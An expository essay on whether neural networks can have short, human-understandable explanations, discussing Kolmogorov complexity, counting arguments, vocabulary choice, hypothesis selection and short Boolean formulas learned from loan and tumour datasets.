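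We also have good reason to expect short rules to work on new cases. Suppose we have seen the machine's answers for only 150 randomly chosen settings, and a rule of 15 bits or fewer fits all of them. The chance that a rule that is wrong on more than a tenth of all settings would fit all 150 answers is less than 0.9¹⁵⁰, or about one in seven million. There are fewer than 65,536 rules of 15 bits or fewer, so the chance that any rule this bad fits all 150 is under 1%. A table of the same 150 answers would give us no information about the other 874 settings.

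This argument works only if we fix and state the vocabulary for measuring conciseness before looking at the data. Otherwise someone could list all the answers, call the list "R", and claim that the theory is one letter long.

### The shortest possible program

The figure of 225 bits depends on the code we chose. The order of the exceptions doesn't matter, for instance, so a code that ignores it could list all 20 in about 139 bits instead of 200. With 100 exceptions, the description in our simple code would be longer than the table, while the code that ignores order would need only about 470 bits for the list. So a long description may just mean that nobody has found a better code.

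Kolmogorov complexity removes this dependence on ingenuity. The Kolmogorov complexity of a function is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, writes it as

*K*(*g*) = min { |*p*| : *U*(*p*, *x*) = *g*(*x*) for all inputs *x* },

where *g* is the function, |*p*| is the length of a program *p*, and *U* is a universal computer, one that can run any program.

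The choice of computer has only a limited effect on a function's complexity. A program for one machine will run on another if we put a translator in front of it, so the function's complexities on the two machines differ by at most about the length of a translator. This difference is negligible for a very complex function, but not for our machine with ten switches, because a translator could easily take thousands of bits.

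A more serious difficulty is that no program can compute *K* for every function. Anyone can show that *K* is at most 225 by producing a program of that length that computes the function. Showing that *K* is no smaller requires ruling out every shorter program, but some of these run forever, and no general method can identify which ones. Kolmogorov complexity is therefore useful for proving theorems, but researchers who want to measure a particular model's complexity have to rely on upper bounds.

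Rao uses Kolmogorov complexity, *K*, to define explainability. A model is a function *f*, and an explanation is a function *g* that approximates it. An explanation counts as interpretable if *K*(*g*) is at most *k*, a threshold for how much complexity people can cope with. Rao proves, in his complexity gap theorem, that if *K*(*g*) is smaller than *K*(*f*) by more than a constant, *g* and *f* give different outputs on at least one input.

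To prove this, suppose *g* and *f* agreed on every input. They would then be the same function, so the shortest program for *g* would also compute *f*, and *K*(*f*) could not be greater than *K*(*g*). This contradicts the assumption. A companion theorem shows that the least complex perfect explanation has complexity exactly *K*(*f*).

These results are correct, but they follow almost directly from the definitions. *K*(*f*) is the length of the shortest program for *f*, so no shorter program computes *f*.

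They also don't show that the error has to be large. For a model with yes-or-no outputs, the theorem guarantees only one wrong answer. We can get a slightly stronger result because we can recover *f* from *g* and a list of the inputs on which they differ. With ten switches, each input on the list takes ten bits, so if *g* is simpler than *f* by 200 bits, it must be wrong on roughly 20 settings or more.

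The same argument proves very little for larger inputs. A 28-by-28-pixel black-and-white image takes 784 bits to specify. If an explanation is a billion bits simpler than a classifier of such images, it must be wrong on more than a million of them. But there are about 10²³⁶ possible images, so the explanation could still be right on almost all of them.

The theorem is also about the shortest program for the function, whose length may have little to do with the network's size on disk. Rao concludes that no representation simpler than the model itself can explain it perfectly. This is true only if "the model itself" means the shortest program. A network with a million weights, stored at 32 bits each, takes up 32 million bits. If it computes "*x*3 and not *x*7", our 15-bit rule matches its outputs perfectly. Euclid's method likewise matches the divisor table perfectly.

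Rao claims stronger results for particular kinds of function, but not all of them hold as he states them. For a function of *n* switches whose outputs are set by coin tosses, he says that any explanation of up to nearly 2ⁿ bits will almost certainly be wrong on at least a quarter of the inputs. A program that stores the first 768 answers of our machine and outputs yes for the remaining 256 settings is a counterexample. It needs 768 bits and a few instructions, and it will be wrong on only about 128 of the 1,024 settings, or an eighth.

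The mistake is in the last step of the proof, where Rao multiplies the number of possible explanations by the chance that a given one comes close. This product is small only for explanations shorter than about 0.18 × 2ⁿ bits. Within that range the result is correct and strong. If coin tosses decided our ten-switch machine's answers, then almost certainly every explanation under about 170 bits would get at least a quarter of them wrong.

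Rao also considers smooth functions, whose outputs can't change faster than a fixed rate as the inputs change. He covers the space of inputs with a grid and stores one value for each cell. With ten cells along each side, two inputs need 100 values and ten inputs need ten billion. He infers that the complexity of explanations grows exponentially with the number of inputs. But a grid is only one way to describe a function, and the sum of ten inputs is a smooth function that can be described in one line. The same sum contradicts his lower limit on the error for every smooth function, because "add the inputs" is a short explanation with no error. His limits may apply to the most irregular smooth functions, but trained networks may not be that irregular.

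Rao then argues that no regulator can have unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations people can interpret, and negligible error at once. The gap theorem does little to support this claim because it rules out only an error of exactly zero.

### How many programs have a short description

Whether a network has a short and exact explanation therefore depends on how complex its function is. Seiller gives a reason to expect that the function will be too complex for such an explanation.

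Seiller defines an algorithm as a diagram of steps, each labelled with an operation on some kind of data. By that definition, the complete list of a network's matrices is already an algorithm. He finds this unsatisfactory because people expect to be able to read and communicate an algorithm. He therefore asks whether a program has a succinct algorithm, one whose size is at most *f*(*n*) for a program of size *n*. Here *f* can be any function, such as the square root, for which *f*(*n*)/*n* tends to zero as *n* grows. He suggests that having a succinct algorithm would be a strong form of explainability.

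He then states that the proportion of programs of size *n* with a succinct algorithm tends to zero as *n* grows. The reason is that there are too few short descriptions to go round. Take programs of 1,000 bits and let *f* be the square root, so that a succinct algorithm can have at most 31 bits:

- There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ programs of 1,000 bits, or about 10³⁰¹.
- There are 2³² − 1 descriptions of 31 bits or fewer, or about 4.3 billion.
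- If each description leads to one program, at most 4.3 billion programs have a succinct algorithm. That is fewer than one in 10²⁹¹.

Even if we ask only for a description ten bits shorter than the program, few 1,000-bit programs have one. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ such programs but fewer than 2⁹⁹¹ descriptions of 990 bits or fewer, so at most one program in 512 has a description that short.

The result requires each description to lead to one program, but Seiller's definition of a succinct algorithm doesn't include this condition. In his framework, many programs can implement the same algorithm. For example, every program implements the algorithm with a single step labelled "do the whole job". That algorithm is extremely short, so without the condition every large program has a succinct algorithm and the result is false. Seiller does mention a fixed procedure for turning algorithms into programs when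 he connects his definition with Kolmogorov complexity. With such a procedure and a fixed list of permitted operations, the counting argument works.

He concludes from it only that we shouldn't expect "generic parameter configurations" to have succinct algorithms. A large network with random weights would almost certainly have no short description, but nobody uses networks like that. Similarly, almost every possible image is meaningless noise, but nearly all the photos on a phone compress well because they show real things.

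Training itself selects unusual programs. Charton's networks learned from computer-generated pairs of numbers, so in principle anyone with the training script and the same random choices could recreate all the weights. The script is far shorter than the weights, so such a network is not a typical program. But the script isn't a succinct algorithm for the network, because the network doesn't run the script when it computes a common divisor, and reading the script wouldn't tell anyone what the network does instead.

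### Whether trained networks are exceptions

In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) are hopeful that people can understand how neural networks work. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out the method a network uses from its weights and activations (the values its units take on a given input). They argue that it depends on a conjecture they call the principle of explanatory optimism. The strong version is that people can understand everything important for the behaviour of an intelligence whose internal workings contain a suitable kind of knowledge. The weak version is that people can understand most of it.

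The paper acknowledges that it offers no arguments for the truth of the principle, but earlier it describes how networks might come to be compressible. The natural world has regularities. For example, a pendulum's position over time can be calculated from an equation and its starting point, so nobody needs to store every position. Training data comes from the world and inherits its regularities, so a network that does well on new cases must have picked some of them up. A network trained on randomised data can memorise its examples, but there are no regularities for it to generalise.

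This doesn't contradict Seiller's count, which covers all programs equally, because Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider the tiny share that training produces and that work on new data. The disagreement is over whether working on new data is enough to make a program likely to have a short description.

The calculation with 150 settings supports only half of that. It shows that a short rule which fits enough examples will probably generalise. The optimists need the converse, that a model which generalises probably has a short description, which isn't true in general. A nearest-neighbour model stores all its training examples and gives each new case the answer of the most similar one. It can recognise handwritten digits very well, but, as Rao notes, its description grows with the number of stored examples. A network might work partly like this, with a few general rules and an enormous number of remembered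 cases.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that some networks memorise answers or rely on collections of faulty rules of thumb, and claim only that researchers have found genuine algorithms in at least some cases. They also worry about "alien concepts", which a network needs for its calculations but nobody can translate into human terms. If important ones are common, a network could have a short description that people still couldn't follow. They don't think compression is enough by itself, since a zip file is shorter than the original but no easier to understand.

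### Evidence that would help to decide

Optimists can prove their case for a particular network by finding a short description that matches it, but pessimists can only point to a growing list of failures. Even if years of searching turn up nothing, a short description may still exist, because no general method can establish that a shorter program is impossible.

A comparison with memorising networks would be more informative than either. Researchers could train two networks of the same design, one on real data and one on the same data with the answers shuffled, and apply the same search for short descriptions to both. If explanatory optimism is right, the search should do much better on the network trained on real data. If it produced equally short and accurate descriptions of both, its scoring method would probably be flawed.

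They could also plot the smallest error they can achieve against the length of the explanation, a curve that Rao defines. For the machine with ten switches, the error drops from about 25% to 2% within the first 15 bits, and then each further exception takes ten bits. If coin tosses set the answers, the error would not drop early, and removing each error would take about two bits throughout. If a network's curve drops steeply at the start, a short rule covers most of what the network does, which is roughly what the weak principle requires. The curves would only be upper limits on the smallest possible error, since someone might find a more accurate explanation of the same length.

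The choice of networks also matters. Tasks such as addition are a natural place to start because people already know a short method for them. Success on these tasks shows that training can find a short algorithm when one exists, but it is much weaker evidence about networks that read X-rays or recognise speech, where nobody knows a short method and one may not exist. To support the claim about "most" behaviour, researchers would have to choose networks without regard to how easy they looked.

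Ayonrinde and Jaburi want each step of an explanation to match the activations in the corresponding layer of the network. This is sensible because an explanation can match the network's outputs without describing how the network computes them. Euclid's method, for example, gives the same answers as the divisor table but doesn't explain how the table works.

Some of the disagreement will remain until somebody makes the principle more precise. Ayonrinde and Jaburi leave it to others to define the kind of intelligence it covers and how to measure "most" of a model's behaviour. Because the principle is about what people can understand, short descriptions alone could not confirm it. Researchers would also have to test what readers can do with those descriptions.

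## Why a short description may still not be understood

Even if researchers found a short and exact description of a trained network, people might still learn nothing from it, because it could be short for reasons that have little to do with the network, or short only in a language its readers don't use.

### Kepler and the stenographer

In the late sixteenth century, the Danish astronomer Tycho Brahe spent about two decades recording the positions of the planets. Johannes Kepler condensed these records into three laws. Planets move in ellipses with the Sun at one focus. A line from the Sun to a planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times. The square of the length of a planet's year is proportional to the cube of its average distance from the Sun.

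Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *Why We Care About Understanding*, point out that a stenographer could also have shortened Brahe's records by copying them in shorthand. This would be a real compression, but it wouldn't teach anyone anything about planets.

A stenographer may even save more bits than Kepler's laws do in a record of planetary positions. Suppose each entry gives a planet's position to the nearest sixtieth of a degree. There are 21,600 possible values, so each position takes about 14.4 bits. If Kepler's laws predict the position to within two sixtieths of a degree, only five values remain, and recording the right one takes about 2.3 bits. The laws therefore save about 12 bits per entry, while a stenographer who cuts 20 letters from the wording of each entry saves nearly 100.

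If we count only the bits for the positions, Kepler's description is much shorter. That count is fair, but to make it we must first decide that the positions matter and the wording doesn't.

Asking about something that isn't in the records is more revealing. Nobody identified Uranus as a planet until 1781. It is about 19.2 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is, so by Kepler's laws its year should last √(19.2³), or about 84 Earth years, and it does. The shorthand would work on other texts with the same wording, but it doesn't help predict where a planet will be. Queloz and Beckmann call compression "promiscuous" because people can shorten the same data by using very different patterns in it, as Kepler did with the motion of the planets and the stenographer did with the notation.

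They fit this contrast into an account of understanding with three theses:

- **Why people have the concept.** People need to know whom to trust and whom to learn from, but they rarely see enough of a person's work to judge. It is quicker to ask for an explanation or pose an unfamiliar problem. Judging that somebody understands is therefore a proxy for judging that they are competent in a wide range of situations.
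- **What understanding is.** To understand a subject is to have a mental model of how its parts depend on one another. A driver may know to pull over when the temperature gauge is in the red, while a mechanic knows how a faulty thermostat stops the coolant from circulating. The mechanic can predict which repair will work.
- **Why human understanding is so concise.** People have limited memories, which already favours economical models. They also need to show others quickly that they understand, and to teach what they know. Both are easier with a few principles that they can state.

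Queloz and Beckmann call compression the "shadow" of understanding because they think it results from having a good mental model. Such a model makes events less surprising, and less surprising events take fewer bits to record. Wilkenfeld, by contrast, treats understanding as a kind of compression.

Queloz and Beckmann's formal definition treats conciseness as part of understanding. It requires a mental model that helps with both prediction and compression, and they count understanding as deeper when the model itself is more compressed. By this definition, if two people predict equally well, the one with the shorter model understands more deeply.

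They also consider people who understand something but can't put it into words, such as a chess grandmaster who senses that a position is weak. They reply that the grandmaster's skill must involve compression, because it carries over to new positions. This doesn't follow, because the nearest-neighbour model from the last section also handles new cases without compressing anything.

Queloz and Beckmann expect an AI system trained only to predict to end up with "opaque understanding", meaning accurate predictions from a model too complicated to communicate. They expect this because such training doesn't require the system to explain its predictions so that people trust it, or to pass on what it has learned. They place many deep learning systems and large climate models in this group.

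This is plausible, but they offer no experiment, and selecting models only for predictive accuracy can also favour simple ones to some extent because, as they note, an overly complex model may mistake accidents in past data for real patterns. That danger shrinks as the data grows, so their prediction seems most likely to hold for systems trained on enormous amounts of data.

Adding social pressure might not make a system readable either. Engineers could train one network to teach another through a very short message, and the two might develop a code that no person can follow. A human expert who needs to win trust quickly may also have an incentive to give a reason that sounds simple instead of the one they actually used.

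### Parity and the choice of vocabulary

Even a description that captures the right patterns may be short in one vocabulary and very long in another. For example, a machine with ten switches might output yes whenever an odd number of them are on, a function called parity. If parity is one of the basic operations, the description is a single symbol applied to the ten switches, and anyone who can count can learn the rule from one sentence.

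If the vocabulary allows only lists of conditions joined by "and", with "or" between the lists, each list must mention all ten switches. If a list left one out, flipping that switch would change the correct answer, but the list would still be satisfied. So each list covers exactly one setting. Half of the 1,024 settings have an odd number of switches on, so the description needs 512 lists of ten conditions, or 5,120 conditions in all.

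The two-part code from the last section does no better. Each of its rules is a single list of conditions, and every such rule is wrong about parity on at least 511 settings. The rule "always no" with its 512 exceptions takes 5,125 bits, five times the length of the complete table, so by this measure parity looks as random as coin tosses.

One problem is that a flat list can't reuse intermediate results. "Exactly one of *p* and *q*" means "*p* or *q*, and not both", which takes three uses of "and" and "or". If we name this result, we can combine it with the next switch in the same way, and continue until we have included all ten. These nine steps take 27 uses of "and" and "or", while the flat list takes thousands.

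No vocabulary is best for everything. If the basic operations are "and" and "exactly one of", with no "or" and no "not", parity is easy to express. But "at least one of the ten switches is on" then takes 1,023 terms when written as a flat formula.

A smaller vocabulary can also make descriptions longer. Queloz and Beckmann discuss the Sheffer stroke, a single symbol meaning "not both", from which logicians can define "and", "or", "not" and the other connectives. With *A* ↑ *B* for "not both *A* and *B*", "*A* or *B*" becomes (*A* ↑ *A*) ↑ (*B* ↑ *B*). Queloz and Beckmann write "*A* if and only if *B*" with eleven strokes. Five are enough, but even the five-stroke version is much harder to read than the usual symbol.

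One recommendation is to add the length of the dictionary to the length of everything people use it to say. By that measure, the Sheffer stroke is a poor choice for everyday reasoning because it shortens the dictionary but lengthens the statements by more, though learning that one symbol is enough does teach people something about logic. The same measure works for parity, where defining a new word lengthens the dictionary once and is worthwhile if the word then shortens enough descriptions. But someone still has to choose the words used to write the definitions.

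Kolmogorov complexity seems to avoid this choice because of the translator argument from the last section. Changing the language can add at most the translator's length, a result called the invariance theorem. Lemeire and Buijsman (2025) write *C* for this length in *Defining and Evaluating the Degrees of Abstraction in Explanations with Kolmogorov Complexity*.

The theorem implies almost nothing for ten switches, because the translator can be longer than the complete table. Parity could therefore be one of the simplest functions in one language and one of the most complex in another.

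A language with odd rankings is easy to construct. For example, we can add a table of 1,024 coin tosses to an ordinary language. In the new language, the program "1" computes the table, and "0" followed by any ordinary program runs that program. The coin tosses then have a one-bit description, and other programs are only one bit longer. A translator back into the ordinary language must contain the table, so *C* is at least about 1,000 bits and the theorem still holds.

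Adding more switches doesn't help with simple functions. Parity and "*x*3 and not *x*7" both have descriptions much shorter than the translator, so the theorem still doesn't determine which is simpler. Two explanations short enough for people to read will often differ in length by less than *C*.

The theorem also covers only languages that can express any program. Decision trees and lists of conditions can't, so there is no fixed limit on how much longer they may be than the shortest program. For example, describing when an odd number of 20 switches are on takes 524,288 lists of 20 conditions each. Lemeire and Buijsman give the example of a chessboard. A tree that describes each black square separately becomes large, while a short program can check whether the row number plus the column number is odd or even.

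It makes sense to measure a description's length in the vocabulary of its intended readers. Parity is then simple for people who can count, but researchers have to find out which concepts their readers already have.

### How general an explanation should be

Even with a fixed vocabulary, the shortest explanation may be too vague. A bank could truthfully tell every refused applicant "You did not meet our criteria" without helping any of them.

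Philosophers illustrate this problem with a pigeon that pecks at anything red. If it pecks at a scarlet card, we could say it did so because the card was scarlet, because it was red, or because it was stimulating. All three explanations are true and about equally long, but most people prefer "red". "Scarlet" wrongly suggests that the pigeon would not have pecked at a crimson card, and "stimulating" also covers food and tickling, which had nothing to do with this peck.

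Lemeire and Buijsman use Kolmogorov complexity to decide which categories an explanation should use. They try to split a category *S* into two smaller ones, *S*₁ and *S*₂, and check whether

*K*(*S*) = *K*(*S*₁) + *K*(*S*₂ given *S*₁),

up to a constant. The last term is the extra information that somebody needs to describe *S*₂ once they have the shortest program for *S*₁. If the equation holds, the category is just a combination of separate things, and splitting it adds no information.

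Suppose the pigeon pecks at red and yellow cards but not orange ones, and somebody invents the word "redow" for "red or yellow". Redow splits into two categories, because describing it requires describing both red and yellow. Squares don't split this way, because dividing them into large and small ones would require specifying a cutoff size, which isn't needed to describe squares. "Bright colours" also counts as a single category, because one number can measure brightness.

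To explain one case, Lemeire and Buijsman look for a largest category that contains it, includes only cases with the same outcome, and doesn't split. For the scarlet card, the explanation is "red". If the pigeon had ignored every other shade of red, the explanation would be "scarlet".

This works well for loans. Suppose a bank's decision tree has one "refuse" leaf for debts between 10,000 and 20,000 and another for debts over 20,000. The bank should give the reason as "debts over 10,000", which covers both leaves and takes fewer numbers to describe than the two separately. If the bank also refuses everyone under 18, "owes over 10,000 or is under 18" splits into two reasons, and the bank should tell the applicant only the one that applies.

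The test is weak because Kolmogorov complexity is independent of the description language only up to a constant. Descriptions of red and yellow are so short that a constant of a few hundred bits would hide any difference between them. Strictly, then, the test can't distinguish "red" from "redow". It gives sensible answers only because Lemeire and Buijsman assume a language in which brightness is a number and redow is not a basic word. They acknowledge the constant and the fact that nobody can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, but they think the shortest program is beyond dispute in many cases.

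Whether people understand a short description also depends on what they can measure. Lemeire and Buijsman imagine scientists who record the pigeon's brain and find a similar process whether it sees a bright colour, gets food or feels a tickle. For those scientists, "something stimulating" would be a single category and a good explanation.

### Simplicity among other virtues

People want more from an explanation than brevity. Wojtowicz and DeDeo (2020), in *From Probability to Consilience*, try to derive several of the qualities that people value from Bayes' rule, the formula for how evidence should change somebody's confidence in an explanation. If we take logarithms, the qualities add up:

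log *P*(explanation given the facts) = descriptiveness + co-explanation + prior + a constant.

Descriptiveness measures how well the explanation predicts each fact separately. Co-explanation measures how much better it predicts the facts together than it would if they were unrelated. The prior covers whatever people can judge before they see the facts, including simplicity.

Suppose a patient has a fever and low blood oxygen. If one infection is the cause, each symptom has a probability of 50%, and both occur together 40% of the time. If the causes are two unrelated conditions, each symptom has a probability of 60%, and both occur together 36% of the time. The infection therefore explains the combination better, even though it explains each symptom less well. In bits, the infection scores −2 for descriptiveness and +0.68 for co-explanation, a total of −1.32. The two conditions score −1.47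 and 0. The infection is also a single cause, which should raise its prior.

Wojtowicz and DeDeo think conspiracy theories appeal to people who weigh these qualities badly. Such theories do well on descriptiveness, because they account for odd facts that official explanations leave out, and on co-explanation, because they trace everything to one plot. They do badly on simplicity because, although "the government did it" is short, each awkward fact requires another accomplice or a larger cover-up. Wojtowicz and DeDeo acknowledge that some conspiracy theories are true, so their argument doesn't refute any particular one.

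Defenders of conciseness can accept most of this. If an explanation's prior probability halves with each extra bit of length, the sum above is the negative of the two-part description length, up to a constant. On this view, accuracy and co-explanation don't conflict with conciseness, as long as the length includes the exceptions.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, offer a longer list. They want a principled way to choose between explanations of neural networks, because researchers have published incompatible explanations of the same one. Besides the Bayesian qualities, they include three groups of virtues from the philosophy of science:

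- From Thomas Kuhn they take accuracy, consistency, breadth, simplicity and fruitfulness, which is success with facts that were not available when somebody proposed the explanation.
- From Karl Popper and David Deutsch they take the requirements that evidence could prove an explanation false and that the explanation is hard to vary.
- From Carl Hempel they take the use of general laws.

They consider simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary the most important criteria for choosing between explanations. One of their examples shows why accuracy isn't enough. A complete record of the calculations a network performs on an input is perfectly accurate, but it compresses nothing, treats every input separately, and gives no new predictions.

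An explanation's simplicity can be measured by the number of things it mentions, its length in bits, or its Kolmogorov complexity. The first two measures can rank explanations differently. For example, some researchers describe a network's activity as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Naming one feature takes about 10 bits if the dictionary has a thousand entries and about 20 if it has a million. Naming three features from the larger dictionary therefore takes about 60 bits, which is more than the 50 needed to name five from the smaller one, even though the description has fewer parts.

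Deutsch illustrates "hard to vary" with the seasons. In a Greek myth, winter comes because the goddess Demeter grieves while her daughter is with Hades. Somebody could replace Demeter with another goddess and predict the same winters. In the modern explanation, the Earth's axis is tilted, so each hemisphere leans towards the Sun for half the year. Changing the details of this explanation would spoil its predictions, such as summer in Australia during the Greek winter.

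Ayonrinde and Jaburi turn the idea into a formula. An explanation *E* is hard to vary if no small edit improves

log *P*(data given *E*) − *k*(*E*),

where *k* is a measure of complexity. If *k* is length in bits, this is the two-part description length again with its sign reversed. Being hard to vary is therefore much less independent of conciseness than its separate place on the list suggests.

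The formula also misses part of Deutsch's point. Replacing Demeter with another goddess doesn't change the score if the description stays the same length. The myth scores badly because deleting the gods would improve the score, leaving "every year has a cold season". That sentence is short, accurate and hard to improve, but it explains nothing. The tilted-axis explanation is longer, so it scores better than that sentence only if the data include more facts, such as the opposite seasons in the two hemispheres, the length of the day at each latitude and the midnight sun. A single angle of about 23.4 degrees accounts for much of the pattern in all of them.

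Removing the gods from an explanation is an uncontroversial use of Ockham's razor, the principle of preferring simpler theories. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity in the Philosophy of Science* distinguishes removing things that explain nothing from preferring fewer things even when each helps explain something. Many arguments for short explanations depend on the second, stronger preference, which needs a separate justification.

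Some virtues of explanations can't be reduced to description length. Wojtowicz and DeDeo note that people prefer explanations that reveal a causal mechanism or compare something new with something familiar. They also say that an explanation must be intelligible before anybody can judge its other qualities, but they leave the question of what makes it intelligible to further research. Ayonrinde and Jaburi don't answer this question either, because they rate interpretability methods by their own criteria and don't test readers.

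### Whether short hypotheses work better on new cases

Some scientists doubt that short explanations are more likely to be true. The biologist Francis Crick, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, thought Ockham's razor was useful in physics but could be "a very dangerous implement in biology".

In the last section's calculation with 150 settings, a rule of 15 bits or fewer that fits all 150 will probably be right on most of the others because there are few rules that short. Shortness matters to the argument only because it limits the number of candidates to at most 65,535. The same guarantee would apply to 65,535 long and ugly rules if somebody had written them down before seeing the data.

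Bennett (2023), in *The Optimal Choice of Hypothesis Is the Weakest, Not the Shortest*, proposes choosing the weakest hypothesis that gets the known examples right, meaning the one that rules out the fewest possibilities. A short hypothesis is not necessarily weak. For example, "all things are blue crabs" is short but rules out nearly everything. Bennett proves that if every possible task is equally likely, choosing the weakest hypothesis gives the best chance of success on a larger task that includes the known examples.

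Bennett also compared the two strategies on addition and multiplication of two-bit numbers. Each example was a string of eight bits, with two for each number and four for the answer, so 3 + 2 = 5 becomes 11 10 0101. There are 16 such strings for each operation. In each trial, the program picked one of the eight positions as the bit to predict and received some of the complete strings. It then found the weakest and the shortest hypotheses that fitted them, and used each to fill in the missing bit in all 16 strings. A trial counted as a success only if all 16 were correct.

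Bennett ran between 75 and 256 trials for each number of examples. The table gives the percentage that succeeded, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Operation | Strings shown | Weakest hypothesis | Shortest hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 6 | 11 ± 3.9 | 10 ± 3.7 |
| Addition | 10 | 27 ± 6.4 | 13 ± 4.8 |
| Addition | 14 | 68 ± 10.6 | 24 ± 9.7 |
| Multiplication | 6 | 5 ± 2.6 | 1 ± 1.1 |
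| Multiplication | 10 | 16 ± 4.5 | 8 ± 3.4 |
| Multiplication | 14 | 46 ± 6.1 | 21 ± 5.0 |

The weakest hypothesis did better in every row, though for addition with six examples the difference is well within the margin of error. Bennett reports that it succeeded between 1.1 and 5 times as often. The fivefold figure comes from multiplication with six examples, where success rates of 5% and 1% mean at most about 13 successes against three.

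The shortest hypothesis was also a rather weak opponent. A program that memorised 14 strings and tossed a coin for the missing bit in each of the other two would succeed a quarter of the time, about as often as the shortest hypothesis did. (With ten strings shown, coin tossing would succeed only once in 64 trials, so the shortest hypothesis was much better than that.)

Vocabulary may be part of the reason. Bennett's program wrote its hypotheses with "and", "or" and "not", which are awkward for expressing parity. The last bit of a sum is the parity of the last bits of the two numbers, so the shortest hypotheses might have done better in a vocabulary that included parity.

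Bennett's second score is the average share of the 16 correct strings that each hypothesis allowed. For addition with ten examples, this was 91% for the weakest hypotheses and 69% for the shortest. But the exact successes are better evidence, because the second score has no penalty for allowing wrong strings as well and so favours hypotheses that rule out little.

The proof depends on Bennett's own formal account of tasks and on the assumption that all tasks are equally likely. If they were, most tasks would have no pattern, and past examples would be little help in predicting new ones. Bennett accepts that another strategy may do better on tasks that suit it. Planets and pendulums follow regular patterns, and if short rules describe most of the tasks people care about, choosing short rules could work better than choosing weak ones.

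Weakness also doesn't make a hypothesis easier to read, since a hypothesis can rule out very little and still take pages to write down. Bennett's program had to find hypotheses that fitted the sums, and nobody had to read them.

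## Two short rules learned from records of loans and pneumonia

Sums are convenient for testing short rules because every example is correct and the symbols have fixed meanings. Records about people are messier. Clerks mislabel them, the records omit many causes, and a banker or doctor has usually acted on each case before the outcome is known. A formula for bad loans and a rule about asthma show what can go wrong. Both are short and easy to read, and they fit their records to some extent.

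### Searching for the best short formula

In *Short Boolean Formulas as Explanations in Practice* (2023), Jaakkola, Janhunen and colleagues searched three public datasets for short formulas. They first turned each record into a list of yes-or-no attributes. Each category, such as a type of job, became its own attribute, and each number, such as the length of a loan, became an attribute for whether it was above the median. Their formulas combine these attributes with ¬ (not), ∧ (and) and ∨ (or). A formula's length is its number of symbols, excluding brackets, so ¬(*p* ∧ *q*) ∨ *r* has length 6.

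The search works like this:

1. Split the records at random into a training half and a test half.
2. Set a maximum length. A solver, which is a program that finds the best solution to a problem stated in logic, looks for the formula within that length that makes the fewest errors on the training half. If several tie, it picks the shortest.
3. Measure that formula's error on the test half.
4. Raise the maximum length and repeat. Stop at about the length where the test error levels off while the training error keeps falling.

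Programs that grow decision trees one question at a time can miss a good combination of questions, but the solver is guaranteed to find a formula with the fewest errors possible for that length on the training half of the data.

The last step is meant to prevent overfitting, which means fitting accidents in the training data. Suppose only two people in the data share a certain combination of attributes, and whether each repaid or defaulted was as random as a coin toss. Half the time they did the same thing, and a formula can predict both correctly. Otherwise it predicts one correctly. On average it is wrong about only a quarter of such people in the training data, but it will be wrong about half of the new ones. With 68 attributes there are about 3 × 10²⁰ possible combinations, so a long enough formula could single out nearly every borrower, while a short one can't.

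Jaakkola and colleagues repeated the procedure on ten random splits, but the formulas and errors they report come from the first split. The last column of the table gives the error from always predicting the more common outcome.

| Dataset | Records | Attributes | Formula length | Formula's error | Best error quoted from other methods | Error of always predicting the commoner outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
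| German loans | 1,000 | 68 | 6 | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| Breast tumours | 683 | 9 | 8 | 0.047 | 0.026 | 0.35 |
| Radar signals | 351 | 34 | 7 | 0.14 | 0.04 | 0.36 |

The researchers chose the lengths using errors on the test half of the data, so the formulas' reported errors may be slightly too low. The other methods include neural networks and naive Bayes, which combines evidence from the attributes as if they were unrelated.

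The tumour formula classes a tumour as benign unless its cells are irregular in shape and either the single epithelial cells are large or the clump is thick and has many bare nuclei. A pathologist could check this rule against what is known about cancer. The radar formula is just as short, but Jaakkola and colleagues concede that its attributes are hard to explain, so a person can calculate its result by hand without knowing what it describes.

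### The loan formula and two applicants

The formula for the loan data is

¬(negative balance ∧ loan longer than the median) ∨ management-level job.

Under this rule, an applicant is a good risk unless they are overdrawn, want a long loan and don't have a management-level job.

Suppose Maria, a skilled mechanic, is overdrawn and asks for a 36-month loan, which is longer than the median. Both conditions in the brackets hold and she has no management job, so the formula classes her as a bad risk. She can easily see that with a shorter loan or some money in her account, she would have been a good risk.

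Jonas is also overdrawn and wants a 36-month loan. He runs a kiosk by himself. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's dataset page, *Statlog (German Credit Data)* (1994), shows that the job category in the formula covers managers, the self-employed, highly qualified employees and officers. The formula therefore classifies Jonas as a good risk, which readers are unlikely to guess from the words "management-level job".

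So a reader who knows the exact categories can predict what the formula gives for any applicant, and what it would have given if the applicant's details had been different. That reader understands the formula by Páez's test, but it is much less clear that they understand lending.

### How much of lending risk the formula explains

Of the 1,000 people in the data, 700 were good risks and 300 were bad, so calling everyone a good risk is wrong 30% of the time. The formula is wrong 27% of the time, which means about 15 fewer mistakes when it is tested on half the data, or 500 people.

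Even this small margin is uncertain. A random half of the data will usually contain between 135 and 165 bad risks, so in the split that produced the formula, calling everyone good might have had an error anywhere from 27% to 33%. Jaakkola and colleagues prove a theorem that helps with a related problem. If *k* attributes are fixed in advance and there are *n* records, the smallest error that any formula achieves on those records is lower than the best achievable error on new cases by at most

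½ √(2ᵏ / *n*)

on average. For three attributes and 1,000 records this is 0.045, which they consider small. But it is larger than the 0.03 that separates the formula from calling everyone good. The theorem also doesn't cover the search for the attributes, and there are 50,116 ways to choose three out of 68. The test half is better evidence than the theorem.

Jaakkola and colleagues say that their errors are comparable with those of other methods. The formula's error rate of 0.27 is close to a neural network's 0.24, but relative to the baseline of 0.30, the formula removes 10% of the errors and the network removes 20%. On the tumour data, the formula removes about 87% of the errors that always predicting "benign" would make.

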